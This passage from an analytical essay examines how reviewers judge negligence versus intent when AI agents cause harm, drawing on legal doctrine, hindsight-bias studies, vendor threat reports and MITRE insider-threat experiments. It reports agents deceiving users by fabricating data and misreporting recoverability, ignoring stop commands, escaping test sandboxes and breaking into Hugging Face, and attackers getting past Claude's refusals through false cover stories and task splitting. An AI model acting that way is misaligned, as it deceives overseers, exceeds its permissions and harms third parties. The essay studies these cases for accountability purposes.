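The researchers accepted that a sensible person could read the wink as evidence of knowledge or of mere negligence, so the 40% is not simply a measure of accuracy. But it does show that three reviewers with the same file could easily choose three different levels. People also leaned towards blame when John was carelessly unaware, with 28% calling him reckless and only 11% blameless. When the researchers added a sentence saying, for example, that "it doesn't occur to John" that the bag might contain drugs, the share choosing negligence rose to 63%. An equally clear record of the employee's thoughts would help in version B, but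 few employees leave one.

Knowing what penalty depends on a person's state of mind can also influence how people judge it. When Ginther and colleagues told participants that a crime required knowledge, 81% still convicted a defendant who had only suspected the truth, almost the same as the 82% who convicted him when the law mentioned no mental state. In another experiment, 33% of participants classified such a defendant as knowing after learning that a conviction depended on it, compared with 18% of those who only applied the definitions. If a firm dismisses staff only for knowing misconduct, a reviewer who thinks an employee deserves dismissal may decide that the employee knew something they only suspected. One remedy is to have somebody classify the state of mind before anyone discusses the penalty.

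The wording of the question can matter even more. In *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, Mott and Solomon (2026) described a car thief who fled from the police, drove the wrong way down a highway and killed another driver. When participants could answer only "knowingly" or "not knowingly", 73% said he caused the death knowingly. When they could also answer "recklessly", 80% chose that and 17% chose "knowingly".

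The effect was smaller when participants answered two separate yes-or-no questions, which let them say yes to both. In that format, 34% said he had acted knowingly, compared with 58% of those asked only about knowledge. In another experiment, participants were less likely to call conduct reckless when the instructions mentioned negligence. An incident form whose only question is "Did the employee know the records were live?" will therefore tend to produce more findings of knowledge than one that lists every level.

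### Judging foresight after the harm

Every reviewer also knows the outcome. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, found that people who had learned the outcome of an event rated that outcome as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. This hindsight bias is a particular problem for findings of negligence, which depend on how foreseeable the harm was.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested whether hindsight changes how people judge a decision about precautions. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Others were told that the city had not taken the precaution and a flood had followed, and decided whether the city had been negligent. About three-quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense, but most of the second group found the city negligent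 for making the same choice. Warning participants about hindsight made no significant difference.

Hindsight may also have affected participants' judgments of the border stories, since every version ended with the discovery of the cocaine. Ginther and colleagues left this question for future research, so it is unknown how much of the participants' tendency to blame came from knowing the outcome.

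A firm can reduce the problem by copying the flood experiment. It can show the approval screen, the employee's training record and the instruction to several people who don't know about the deletion, and ask what they would have checked. If most of them would have approved the list unread, the risk was less obvious than it looks after the loss. In the Rathbun case, reviewers would read the personality file without knowing about the attack and predict what the agent might do. Shambaugh writes that it is easy to see how an agent with that file would produce such a post, but he already knew that it had.

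### Liability for careless use

Careless delegation closely resembles negligent entrustment, an older legal doctrine that makes a person liable for giving a dangerous object to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to a drunk friend. Giving an agent the password to a live database after it has already deleted the wrong files looks similar. But American courts developed the doctrine for objects handed to people, and mostly for physical harm, so it fits less well when the recipient is an AI agent or the harm is to someone's reputation. A court would more likely apply ordinary negligence, but it would still ask what the delegator already knew about how the agent behaved.

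*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defence. Rathbun's operator could not escape a claim in California simply by proving that the agent had acted alone, but could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

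AB 316 doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer. Yao proposes to do this by examining the harmful step in the agent's log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Was it irreversible, legally significant, harmful to others or otherwise high-risk, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

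If the step was a means to the user's goal, the agent resembles an independent contractor, whose client chooses the result but not the method. The user is responsible mainly for methods they controlled or knowingly approved. If the agent substituted a goal of its own, it resembles an employee who abandons the job for private business, and liability moves to the developer. In both cases, Yao expects developers to make the agent ask for confirmation before high-risk actions. A user who knowingly turns off such protections may have to bear part of the loss.

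In version B, the deletion served the employee's goal, the agent had permission, and it asked for confirmation. Under this framework, the employee would probably bear part of the responsibility. The Rathbun case began as ordinary delegation but became closer to the agent's own project when the agent wrote the attack. It then raised the question of why the software let the agent publish without a review. According to Yao, the operator's share of responsibility depends on how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs.

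Yao avoids relying on the user's state of mind, which is hard to prove from vague instructions. The framework is therefore practical for compensating victims, although no court has tested it. It would not distinguish version B from version C, since their logs match.

Pearson's *Whodunit?*, a student article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes a "negligence shield" that would protect end users from liability for an AI system's wrongful act unless they were at least reckless. Pearson argues that ordinary users can't be expected to predict systems that even the designers don't fully understand, and that fear of lawsuits would discourage them from using AI. Developers know the technology and can prevent accidents more cheaply, so Pearson would hold them, or the companies that market the systems, liable instead. In one precedent, a court declined to punish a lawyer who had submitted cases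 invented by Google's chatbot, even though he was "perhaps even grossly negligent". The gross negligence standard also matters in bank scams.

The shield has three exceptions: users with technical expertise in AI, users who had already seen the same system cause similar harm, and users who chose a system obviously designed to be dangerous. Rathbun's operator might fall under the first because they had set up an agent on a virtual machine with scheduled tasks and several models. They would have fallen under the second if the agent had attacked anyone else during the six days.

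Pearson's reasoning fits chatbots better than agents. A developer can reduce how often a chatbot invents court cases, but it cannot know that one customer has connected an agent to a live database with no backup. The user made that connection and could often have prevented the harm more easily than the developer, by reading a list or restricting a permission. The exceptions also create odd incentives. Users would be better protected the less they learned about AI, and Pearson accepts that a developer could remove the shield by making every new user take a tutorial.

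The shield would also make liability depend on the boundary between negligence and recklessness. Over a quarter of Ginther's participants called John reckless in stories written to suggest negligence, so a jury could easily deny the shield to a user who deserved it. Such errors matter less under Yao's approach of dividing the loss, because a small misjudgement about the user changes the user's share of the loss instead of deciding the whole case.

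### When the product is at fault

A broader objection is that blaming the person who delegated excuses a badly designed product. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that investigators are wrong to ask who gave the agent too much authority. Users approve tasks, such as building a database, while permission settings control individual operations, such as running a command. The harm comes from the combined outcome, which nobody is asked to approve. A log might show forty-seven approvals from a user who never learned what the steps would produce together.

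Huang's main example is an entrepreneur who spent days building software with an agent from Replit. He set limits and wrote the important ones in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives, invented 4,000 fake users to hide the damage and falsely told him the data was unrecoverable. In another case, a researcher at Meta told an agent to suggest which emails to delete but to wait for her approval before acting. The agent's memory system lost that instruction, and the agent began deleting emails and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone. Both users took precautions that would have worked with a human assistant, but the products failed to enforce them, so neither user was obviously careless.

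The objection has less force in the Rathbun case. OpenClaw let an agent rewrite its own personality and publish without review, and a better product would have held the attack as a draft. But the operator had also told the agent not to ask, so the product's flaws don't excuse the operator.

Employers can also create the risk. Huang reports that Amazon set a target for its engineers to use its AI coding tool for at least 80% of their weekly work. Weeks later, the tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, causing a 13-hour outage. An engineer under such a target has less time to check each step. A colleague in the same position would probably check no more, which under the substitution test suggests that the employer is at fault.

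In version B, the agent showed the employee a list of every record it was about to delete, so not reading it is harder to excuse than anything the entrepreneur did. But the screen's design also matters, because a list of several thousand names with one button at the bottom is easy to skip. A line such as "3,200 of these customers bought something this year" would take two seconds to read. If the firm could have added that line and didn't, it should accept part of the blame before it disciplines the employee.

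## Deliberate manipulation

In version C, the employee wanted the firm to lose its customer records and approved the deletion for that reason. This is deliberate manipulation because the employee had a harmful purpose and chose a way to achieve it.

Few people who misuse agents want harm for its own sake. An extortionist wants money and a spy wants information, but neither can get it unless someone else loses something, so the harm is part of the plan. The employee who knew that live records would be deleted but only wanted disk space caused harm as a side effect. A reviewer can tell the two cases apart by imagining that the firm had a complete backup elsewhere. The employee would still have gained the disk space, but the plan in version C would have failed.

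People who do this usually hide their purpose, but some don't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who put stolen data on a public website to pressure a technology company into paying. Concealment doesn't prove a harmful purpose, because embarrassment or fear of losing their job might also lead the employee in version B to lie about having read the list.

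### Users, operators and outsiders

The harmful purpose can belong to the user, the operator or an outsider. In version C it belongs to the user, who misused an agent the firm had set up for ordinary work. A criminal who builds an agent to run romance scams is a malicious operator. An outsider hijacks someone else's agent or access, for instance by planting instructions in an email. One group of extortionists stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so tracing those attacks to the key's owner would have led to another victim.

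Chocron and colleagues separate cases with benign operators from those with malicious ones. They sort the benign cases by what failed and the malicious cases by who or what the operator attacked.

| Operator | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Failure by the agent | An agent told to reduce cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work, and ends up harassing customers |
| Benign | Failure by the operator | A badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour and slows a service for everyone |
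| Benign | Interference from the environment | Hidden text on a web page leads an agent to send data to a stranger |
| Malicious | Attack on computer systems | An agent breaks into a network and copies its data |
| Malicious | Attack on individuals | An agent runs romance scams on hundreds of people at once |
| Malicious | Attack on groups | An agent spreads disinformation through hundreds of invented personas |
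| Malicious | Attack on shared resources | An agent commits benefits fraud or vandalises an open reference work |
| Malicious | Attack on other AI systems | An agent probes a moderation system for blind spots |

The researchers designed this scheme for tracing an agent to an account, where what matters most is whether the operator will try to evade tracing. It works less well for judging everyone involved. Applied strictly, it would classify version C as unintentional harm because the operator, the firm, did not want the loss. It also classifies a hijacked agent as benign, even though the hijacker meant the harm. A reviewer therefore has to consider the user, the operator and any outsider separately.

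### What vendors' threat reports document

Companies that host AI models investigate deliberate misuse and publish some of their findings. OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including networks that ran scams, covert influence operations and cyberattacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over one year for malicious cyber activity. The holders of 560 of these accounts had used Claude to develop malware.

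Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in November 2025. A group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a spying campaign against roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. The company believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains how the group got the model to help, even though it was trained to refuse such work. The operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, and gave them to separate copies of the agent.

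The agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps: moving from scouting to breaking in, using stolen credentials, and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agent spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to remove.

Security firms do attack their clients' systems to test them, so almost any single request was consistent with the cover story, but the campaign as a whole was not. A real tester has a client who agreed to the test, but these targets included government agencies, banks and chemical manufacturers in several countries. A tester also reports weaknesses to the client. These operators had the agent sort stolen data by intelligence value and create a hidden account for later use, and they apparently passed their access to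 other teams.

The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. The volume of activity was weaker evidence of intent. At peak, the agents made thousands of requests, several per second. This proves automation, but a badly configured agent can make just as many.

In other cases, the evidence came partly from links between accounts or from outside the conversations:

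- One person had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025).
- OpenAI (2025) connected several accounts used to develop malware to one Russian-speaking operator. Account holders had posted evidence of their work in a criminal group's Telegram channel.
- A lead from WhatsApp started the investigation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which concerned a scam network in Cambodia.
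- Investigators found online activity that matched tactics a user had described to ChatGPT, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) recounts. The targets included critics of the Chinese government.

An innocent explanation has to account for all the facts together. A stranger might have stolen one account, but that wouldn't explain why the same person ran five others for the same purpose.

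These reports are a limited guide to intent. Anthropic chose its 2026 case studies because they were notable, and warns that they are not typical. Guru and colleagues studied only banned accounts, so their figures can't show how often innocent users make the same requests. A vendor also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors often combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models.

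### Feigned confusion

The spies pretended to be experts with a good purpose. An adversary can also pretend to be a novice with no purpose. An agent may explain a refusal to a confused user and let them try again. After the harm, an employer is more likely to retrain a confused employee than to dismiss them or call the police.

Pretending to be a novice works because real novices cause serious harm. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. They designed their risk score so that such a case still gets attention even though the user's intent is "effectively zero".

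Technical skill used to be a better check on such claims, because someone who had broken into a network step by step could hardly say they didn't know what they were doing. Now the agent can supply the skill, and Anthropic's threat team no longer considers an attack's sophistication a reliable sign of who is behind it. Across the 832 banned accounts, a person's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). A reviewer can't assume that a damaging attack needed an expert, or that a real beginner meant no harm.

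It is also harder to check a claim of confusion than a claim of expertise. A reviewer can phone the security firm and ask to see the contract, but nobody can confirm what the employee in version A believed about the test copy. The most useful evidence is therefore behaviour that costs an adversary more than it costs an honest person. Saying "I thought it was a test copy" costs both of them nothing. Some other facts are harder to fake:

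- **Accepting a safe alternative.** If the agent had offered to archive the records instead of deleting them, an employee who only wanted to tidy up would lose little by agreeing. The employee in version C would lose the whole point of the deletion.
- **Reporting the loss early.** An honest employee who notices the mistake wants the firm to recover the data. An adversary who reports it while recovery is still possible undoes their own work.
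- **Earlier records.** A message from the previous week asking whether the agent used a copy supports version A. An adversary would have had to plan the excuse before the deletion.
- **Past competence.** An employee who repaired the live database last month can't easily claim not to recognise it.

None of these is conclusive. An innocent person may delay reporting a mistake out of fear. An adversary can prepare an excuse weeks ahead, and may report the loss promptly once they know the backups are gone.

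### Wilful blindness

Some people don't have to feign ignorance because they arrange not to know. This wilful blindness lies on the border between careless delegation and deliberate manipulation, because the person never confirms the harmful fact but avoids it on purpose.

The US Supreme Court held in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011) that wilful blindness requires a person to believe that a fact very probably exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A reckless person only knows of a substantial risk. In that case, a company bought a rival's deep fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied it. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying. The dispute was civil, but the Court took the idea of wilful blindness from criminal law. The Court's test is stricter than the *Model Penal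 Code*'s, which requires no deliberate step.

Suppose a sales manager tells an agent to get a competitor's confidential price list, switches off the activity log and adds, "I don't want to know how." The agent uses a leaked password. The manager never ordered a break-in and can truthfully deny knowing about one, but switching off the log was a deliberate step. A reviewer would need evidence that the manager suspected the agent might break in, since people also switch off logs to save storage or protect privacy.

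The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on a software maintainer, avoided learning what it was doing by telling it "you respond, dont ask me". Convenience is enough to explain this instruction, and nothing shows that the operator already suspected an attack. It would have been much stronger evidence of deliberate avoidance if the operator had sent it after a complaint about harassment.

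Wilful blindness can establish that a person knew about a harm, but it doesn't show that they wanted it. The sales manager's plan depended on getting a confidential list, so strong suspicion makes the case close to ordinary theft. By contrast, an employee who only wanted disk space, but didn't read the deletion list because they suspected what was on it, should be grouped with people who knowingly cause harm.

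### Intent without malice

Testers, pranksters and researchers may deliberately steer an agent towards a forbidden act without wanting to cause serious harm. A tester hired by a firm to find out whether its agent will delete live records has no harmful purpose if they work on a copy. Trying it on the live database without permission, trusting that a backup exists, is reckless even if the result is useful.

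A prankster who gets a colleague's agent to send a silly email to the whole office wants to embarrass the colleague, so this is deliberate manipulation, though the harm is small. If the email also reveals a medical record that the prankster didn't know was attached, the reviewer should judge that harm separately because the prankster didn't intend it.

Johnson (2026) notes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that the US Department of Justice has moved away from prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But a record as a researcher doesn't guarantee good faith. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's 2026 report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies they had also broken into and extorted. Better evidence of good faith is whether the person had permission, stayed within it, and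 returned or destroyed what they found.

Innocent people can also look hostile. When Hugging Face's staff investigated the break-in of July 2026, they submitted the intruder's commands to commercial AI models for analysis. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff had to use a model on their own computers instead.

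### The Hugging Face intrusion

The break-in looked like the work of a criminal. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July 2026, before anyone knew the source. The company described an "attacker" who had stolen credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, and it informed the police. It thought the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open model without any.

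Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking ability. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and put them in sandboxes without direct internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Stuck agents found flaws in a service that supplied software packages to the sandboxes. They used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, then looked for answers elsewhere. Hugging Face seemed a likely source. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer but kept going because they had wrongly concluded that the test would also check how they had found it.

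No person directed the intrusion. The agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

A comparison with the 2025 espionage campaign shows which evidence points to a hostile person.

| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Thousands of requests at peak | More than 17,000 recorded events |
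| Persistence | Sustained until detected | Continued for days |
| Stolen credentials | Yes | Yes |
| Who chose the target | People | Agents looking for test answers |
| Human approval of the main steps | Yes | No |
| Use of the data | Sorted for intelligence value | Searched for test answers |

The first three rows are nearly the same, so volume, persistence and stolen credentials can't establish that a person meant the harm. The last three rows depend on what people chose, approved or wanted, and Hugging Face could see little of this from its own logs. Treating the intruder as hostile was a sensible way to contain the attack, but it would have been a poor basis for deciding whom to punish.

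Johnson writes that the law professor Paul Ohm told a US Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. That is a fair description of the acts, but the substitution changes whose knowledge is at issue. An employee who wrote "arguably unauthorized" would have known that the access might be illegal, whereas when an agent writes it, no person knows this until someone reads the log.

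This matters under the hacking law because prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson he would not look to a charge under the current statute. A civil claim may not need the same proof. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that a public interest law group has sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct.

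No hostile person was involved, so the remaining question is whether OpenAI was careless. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that US Senator Josh Hawley called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless". In late May, one of the company's teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant, and the tests resumed. This is good evidence that OpenAI should have known about the danger, but weaker evidence that the people who restarted the tests did know.

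Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that after several such incidents AI companies can no longer say they didn't know. That is a persuasive argument that the companies were reckless. But knowledge, as the *Model Penal Code* defines it, would require near certainty that a particular test would lead to a break-in, and a few earlier incidents don't establish that.

### Why bad side effects look intended

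Reviewers may still feel that a company or an employee who accepted a serious risk caused the harm intentionally. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) tested this reaction in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language*. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. The second version is the same except that the programme helps the environment.

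Of the people who read the harm story, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read the help story said he had helped it intentionally, although he had the same knowledge and was equally indifferent in both. Many Labs 2 (2018), a replication project, repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people, who rated how intentional the side effect was on a seven-point scale. The average ratings were about 5.3 for harm and 2.2 for help.

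Researchers agree that the effect exists but dispute the cause. Knobe thinks moral judgement is part of how people ordinarily apply the word "intentionally". Others think blame distorts people's judgement of what was intentional, or that people say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like an excuse. Edouard Machery (2008) proposed that people see a bad side effect as a cost that someone knowingly accepts. In one of his stories, a man buys a large drink without caring that it costs an extra dollar, and most people say he paid the extra dollar intentionally. When the drink comes with a free souvenir cup, far fewer say he got the cup intentionally. Neither story raises a moral issue. But Ron Mallon (2008) found the original pattern even in stories where the character would not regard the bad effect as a cost.

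Legal training doesn't seem to remove the problem. Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde (2017) surveyed professional judges in France, who considered a side effect more intentional when it was severe than when it was mild.

The risk of confusing two cases matters more to a reviewer than the explanation does. Like Knobe's chairman, the employee who wanted disk space knew the harm would follow and didn't care. A reviewer who asks whether this employee "intentionally destroyed customer records" will probably get a yes, and may then treat the case like version C. It is safer to ask whether the employee knew the records were live, and then whether they wanted the firm to lose them.

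A reviewer can also imagine the opposite outcome. Suppose the deletion had saved the firm from a fine for keeping old data, and the employee had known it would but hadn't cared. If the reviewer wouldn't say the employee saved the firm intentionally, then knowledge and indifference aren't enough to show that the employee harmed it intentionally.

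## What insider-threat experiments show about behaviour and intent

A reviewer usually has to judge from an employee's behaviour alone whether they hoped the firm would lose its records. An indicator is an observable behaviour that is more common among people with one intent than among people with another.

According to MITRE, most of what security teams call indicators doesn't meet that definition. Teams often pick a behaviour from one memorable case, or a trait that many known insiders shared, without checking how common it is among everyone else. Heavy drinking, for example, is useless for finding spies even if dozens of known spies drank heavily, because so many loyal employees do too. Finding a real indicator requires comparing malicious insiders with people who lack the harmful intent.

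Such a comparison is rarely possible with real thefts, because companies are reluctant to share details and few case studies record what the thief did on the computer. MITRE's researchers therefore ran experiments in which they assigned each participant's intent.

### One task, two motives

*Human Behavior, Insider Threat, and Awareness* (Caputo, Stephens and colleagues, 2009) describes the first experiment, with 61 MITRE staff members. Each received a laptop that monitored their activity. They had ten hours, spread over a week, to search MITRE's internal network and the internet for information and hand in their findings on a CD.

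Every participant played someone in financial trouble. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two roles. In the malicious role, the participant had accepted a better-paid job that required them to bring inside information about a sensitive contract. In the benign role, they were researching a topic for a high-profile team, and excellent work would earn them a promotion and a pay rise.

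The researchers could tell one group to act maliciously, but telling the other group not to would have given away the purpose of the study. So they told everyone that the study was a test of software that blocks keystroke logging, which also gave participants a reason to consent to monitoring. The study was double-blind, so neither the participants nor the person running the sessions knew the hypotheses. The researchers later excluded a few people who had guessed them.

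Malicious users ran more searches than benign users, downloaded as many documents as they could find and handed over most of them whole. They delivered 375 megabytes on average, compared with 69 for benign users, who collected less and spent time organising and synthesising what they found. Malicious users also showed signs of trying to evade the monitoring, while benign users showed no significant signs.

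The researchers considered the two scenarios balanced in everything except intent, but the roles also called for different outputs. A team that asked for research wants a synthesis, whereas a competitor may prefer the original documents. An honest employee handing a project to a successor would also copy whole documents. Some of the gap between 375 and 69 megabytes may therefore reflect what the recipient needed. The evasion is harder to explain by the recipient's needs, since neither output required it.

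An average is also weak evidence about an individual. A few enormous downloads could have raised the malicious group's figure, so a reviewer can't conclude that an employee who copied 300 megabytes was probably stealing. The reviewer would need to know how many people in each group copied that much.

### Two larger experiments

MITRE ran two more experiments, each with 150 employees on a live corporate network. In 2018 the participants worked on the organisation's premises, and searched for and collected sensitive information without removing it. MITRE's *Malicious Insiders’ Information Search and Collection Indicators from UAM* explains the motive for this research: security tools mostly look for broken rules, so they miss insiders who misuse access they legitimately have. ("UAM" is user activity monitoring, which records what people do on their work computers.)

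The 2021 participants worked remotely because of the pandemic, and also had to send the information out of the network without getting caught. MITRE's *Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) describes three groups:

- Benign participants sent the information to a government customer as part of their job.
- Malicious participants had a nearly identical scenario but sent it to a competitor.
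- "Super malicious" participants had the malicious scenario and deep expertise in cyber attack and defence.

This design reduced the problem with the first experiment, because all three groups had to deliver internal information to an outsider. Sensors recorded more than 10 terabytes of data on everyone's activity during the task and in the weeks before and after it. The researchers also used interviews and questionnaires to find out why participants acted as they did.

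MITRE later combined the 2018 and 2021 data, which covered 8,626 different computer activities. MITRE's *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) reports that malicious employees searched for and collected information differently from benign employees doing the same task. Most of the indicators worked for both office and remote staff, and a pattern that appears in two groups three years apart is less likely to be a coincidence. Most of the indicators also depended on data that only the employee's computer could provide, so a firm that monitors only its network would miss them.

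Anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal behaviour, did not help find the malicious participants. Unusual behaviour often has an innocent cause. MITRE advises organisations not to treat out-of-hours work as an indicator unless it is extreme, because a parent who catches up on work after the children are asleep would otherwise look suspicious. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in cybersecurity, reports that detectors still produce far more false positives than analysts can review. An analyst has to know the person's role, their current task and the data they are handling to tell malicious activity from unusual but legitimate work.

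### What the reanalysis found

In 2023 MITRE re-examined the data to learn, among other things, how malicious participants had removed information and concealed what they were doing. Many of the methods these participants described in interviews broke no rule or policy. According to MITRE's *Identifying and Reverse Engineering Data-Driven Cyber Risk Indicators*, some were things other staff did every day for legitimate work. Many of the transfers appeared in the logs, but the researchers found it difficult to tell malicious ones from legitimate ones.

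A reviewer can't clear someone because they followed every rule, or condemn them because a log shows they transferred data. MITRE concluded that organisations should focus on risky behaviour before the data leaves. Its researchers are still matching participants' interview answers to the sensor records.

The researchers also tested whether the order of activities matters. Searching, opening a file and then printing it, for example, might be more or less suspicious than doing the same things in another order. They generated 5,957,005 sequences from about 8,000 activities, and only 13 looked potentially useful for identifying malicious participants. MITRE now recommends looking for risky activities that occur together in any order, though it doesn't yet know how close together in time they should be.

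That result contrasts with how a commercial partner has described the research. DTEX Systems, which sells software for monitoring employees, ran the 2021 study jointly with MITRE, and MITRE (2022) names the Australian Cyber Collaboration Centre as the study's sponsor. DTEX's co-founder Mohan Koo says in MITRE's *INSIDE-R PROTECT®* that the research found indicators and sequences that "appear in nearly every insider threat event". Even if that is true, it doesn't make them useful, because they could be just as common in innocent work, as logging on to a computer is.

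The 13 sequences could be flukes. Even if none of the nearly six million sequences were related to intent, a test that wrongly accepts 5% of useless sequences would accept almost 300,000, and one that wrongly accepts one in a million would accept about six. MITRE is therefore right to say "potentially", and testing the 13 on new participants is the way to find out. Single activities carry the same risk on a smaller scale, since a 5% error rate across 8,626 of them would produce about 430 false discoveries.

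### What the experiments leave out

Random assignment makes these studies stronger evidence than any collection of criminal cases, because the people in the malicious group were not already more dishonest or more desperate. But they were playing a part with no risk of prison, and may have done what they imagined a thief would do. Caputo and colleagues found that it took considerable effort and repetition to make participants understand the importance of their role. A real thief wouldn't need that coaching and might have spent months planning.

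The experiments also had no careless group. Every benign participant was doing a legitimate job, so the results can't show how someone who approves a list without reading it differs from someone who wants the loss. A hurried employee might well copy everything and sort it out later, as the malicious users did in the first study. The tasks involved collecting information and, in 2021, sending it out, so the results are more relevant to leaks than to deletions. In version C, they might help if the employee had copied the customer records for the competitor before having the agent delete them.

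MITRE gives its full lists of indicators to people who run insider-risk programmes, but doesn't publish them. Publishing the lists could teach thieves what to avoid, but withholding them makes it hard for independent researchers to test the indicators on other populations. MITRE is collecting real insider cases from government and industry for a new framework. Those cases could show whether the indicators from role-played theft also appear in real theft.

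### From an indicator to a probability

Even a well-tested indicator doesn't directly give the probability that a particular person meant harm. That also depends on the base rate, which is how common each kind of case is before anyone considers the evidence about this one. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(adversarial | indicator) = P(indicator | adversarial) × P(adversarial) ÷ P(indicator)

The vertical bar means "given that". The left-hand side is the probability that a case is adversarial given that the indicator is present, which is what the reviewer wants to know. The right-hand side contains the share of adversarial cases that show the indicator, the base rate of adversarial cases, and the share of all cases that show the indicator.

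Suppose a vendor has 10,000 sessions in which an agent caused harm. All the numbers here are invented. The user was adversarial in 2% of the sessions, careless in 18% and honestly mistaken in 80%. An indicator appears in 80% of the sessions with adversarial users, 20% of those with careless users and 5% of those with honestly mistaken users.

| Invented example | Adversarial | Careless | Honest | Total |
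|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 200 | 1,800 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with the indicator | 160 | 360 | 400 | 920 |
| Sessions that also have a second, independent indicator | 128 | 72 | 20 | 220 |

Of the 920 flagged sessions, 160 (17%) are adversarial. The formula gives the same answer: 0.80 × 0.02 ÷ 0.092 = 0.17. An honest mistake is still the most likely explanation, at 43%, because honest users are so numerous that 5% of them outnumber 80% of the adversaries. A reviewer told that the indicator appears in 80% of adversarial cases may wrongly conclude that a flagged user is 80% likely to be an adversary.

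A second indicator of the same strength helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. It appears in 80% of the 160 remaining adversarial sessions, 20% of the 360 careless ones and 5% of the 400 honest ones. The probability that a session with both indicators is adversarial is 128 ÷ 220, or 58%.

The second indicator removes nearly all the honest users, but 72 careless users remain, a group MITRE's experiments did not include. Requiring both indicators also misses 72 of the 200 adversarial sessions, which lack at least one of them. A 58% chance that a flagged user is an adversary is enough to justify a closer look but hardly enough to dismiss someone, since the decision would be wrong for about two people in every five.

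### When two indicators overlap

The jump from 17% to 58% depends on the indicators being independent within each group. Among honest users, for example, those who show the first must be no more likely than the others to show the second. Many pairs are not independent. Someone who downloads an unusual number of documents will usually download an unusual number of megabytes too, whatever their intent.

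At the extreme, the second indicator appears whenever the first does, so it adds no information and the probability stays at 17%. In an intermediate case, the second indicator might appear in 90% of the adversarial sessions that have the first, 60% of the careless ones and 50% of the honest ones. These figures are also invented, and are compatible with each indicator appearing in 80% of adversarial, 20% of careless and 5% of honest sessions overall. Both indicators would then appear in 144 adversarial, 216 careless and 200 honest sessions, making the probability 144 ÷ 560, or about 26%, compared with 58% if the indicators were assumed to be independent.

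MITRE's advice to look for combinations of activities therefore works best when the activities have different causes. In the deleted-records case, a signed contract with a competitor and a message to a friend about the new job count as one piece of evidence, because both follow from the job change. An export of the customer list just before the deletion would be further evidence, although someone changing jobs might also copy their contacts without wanting the firm to lose them.

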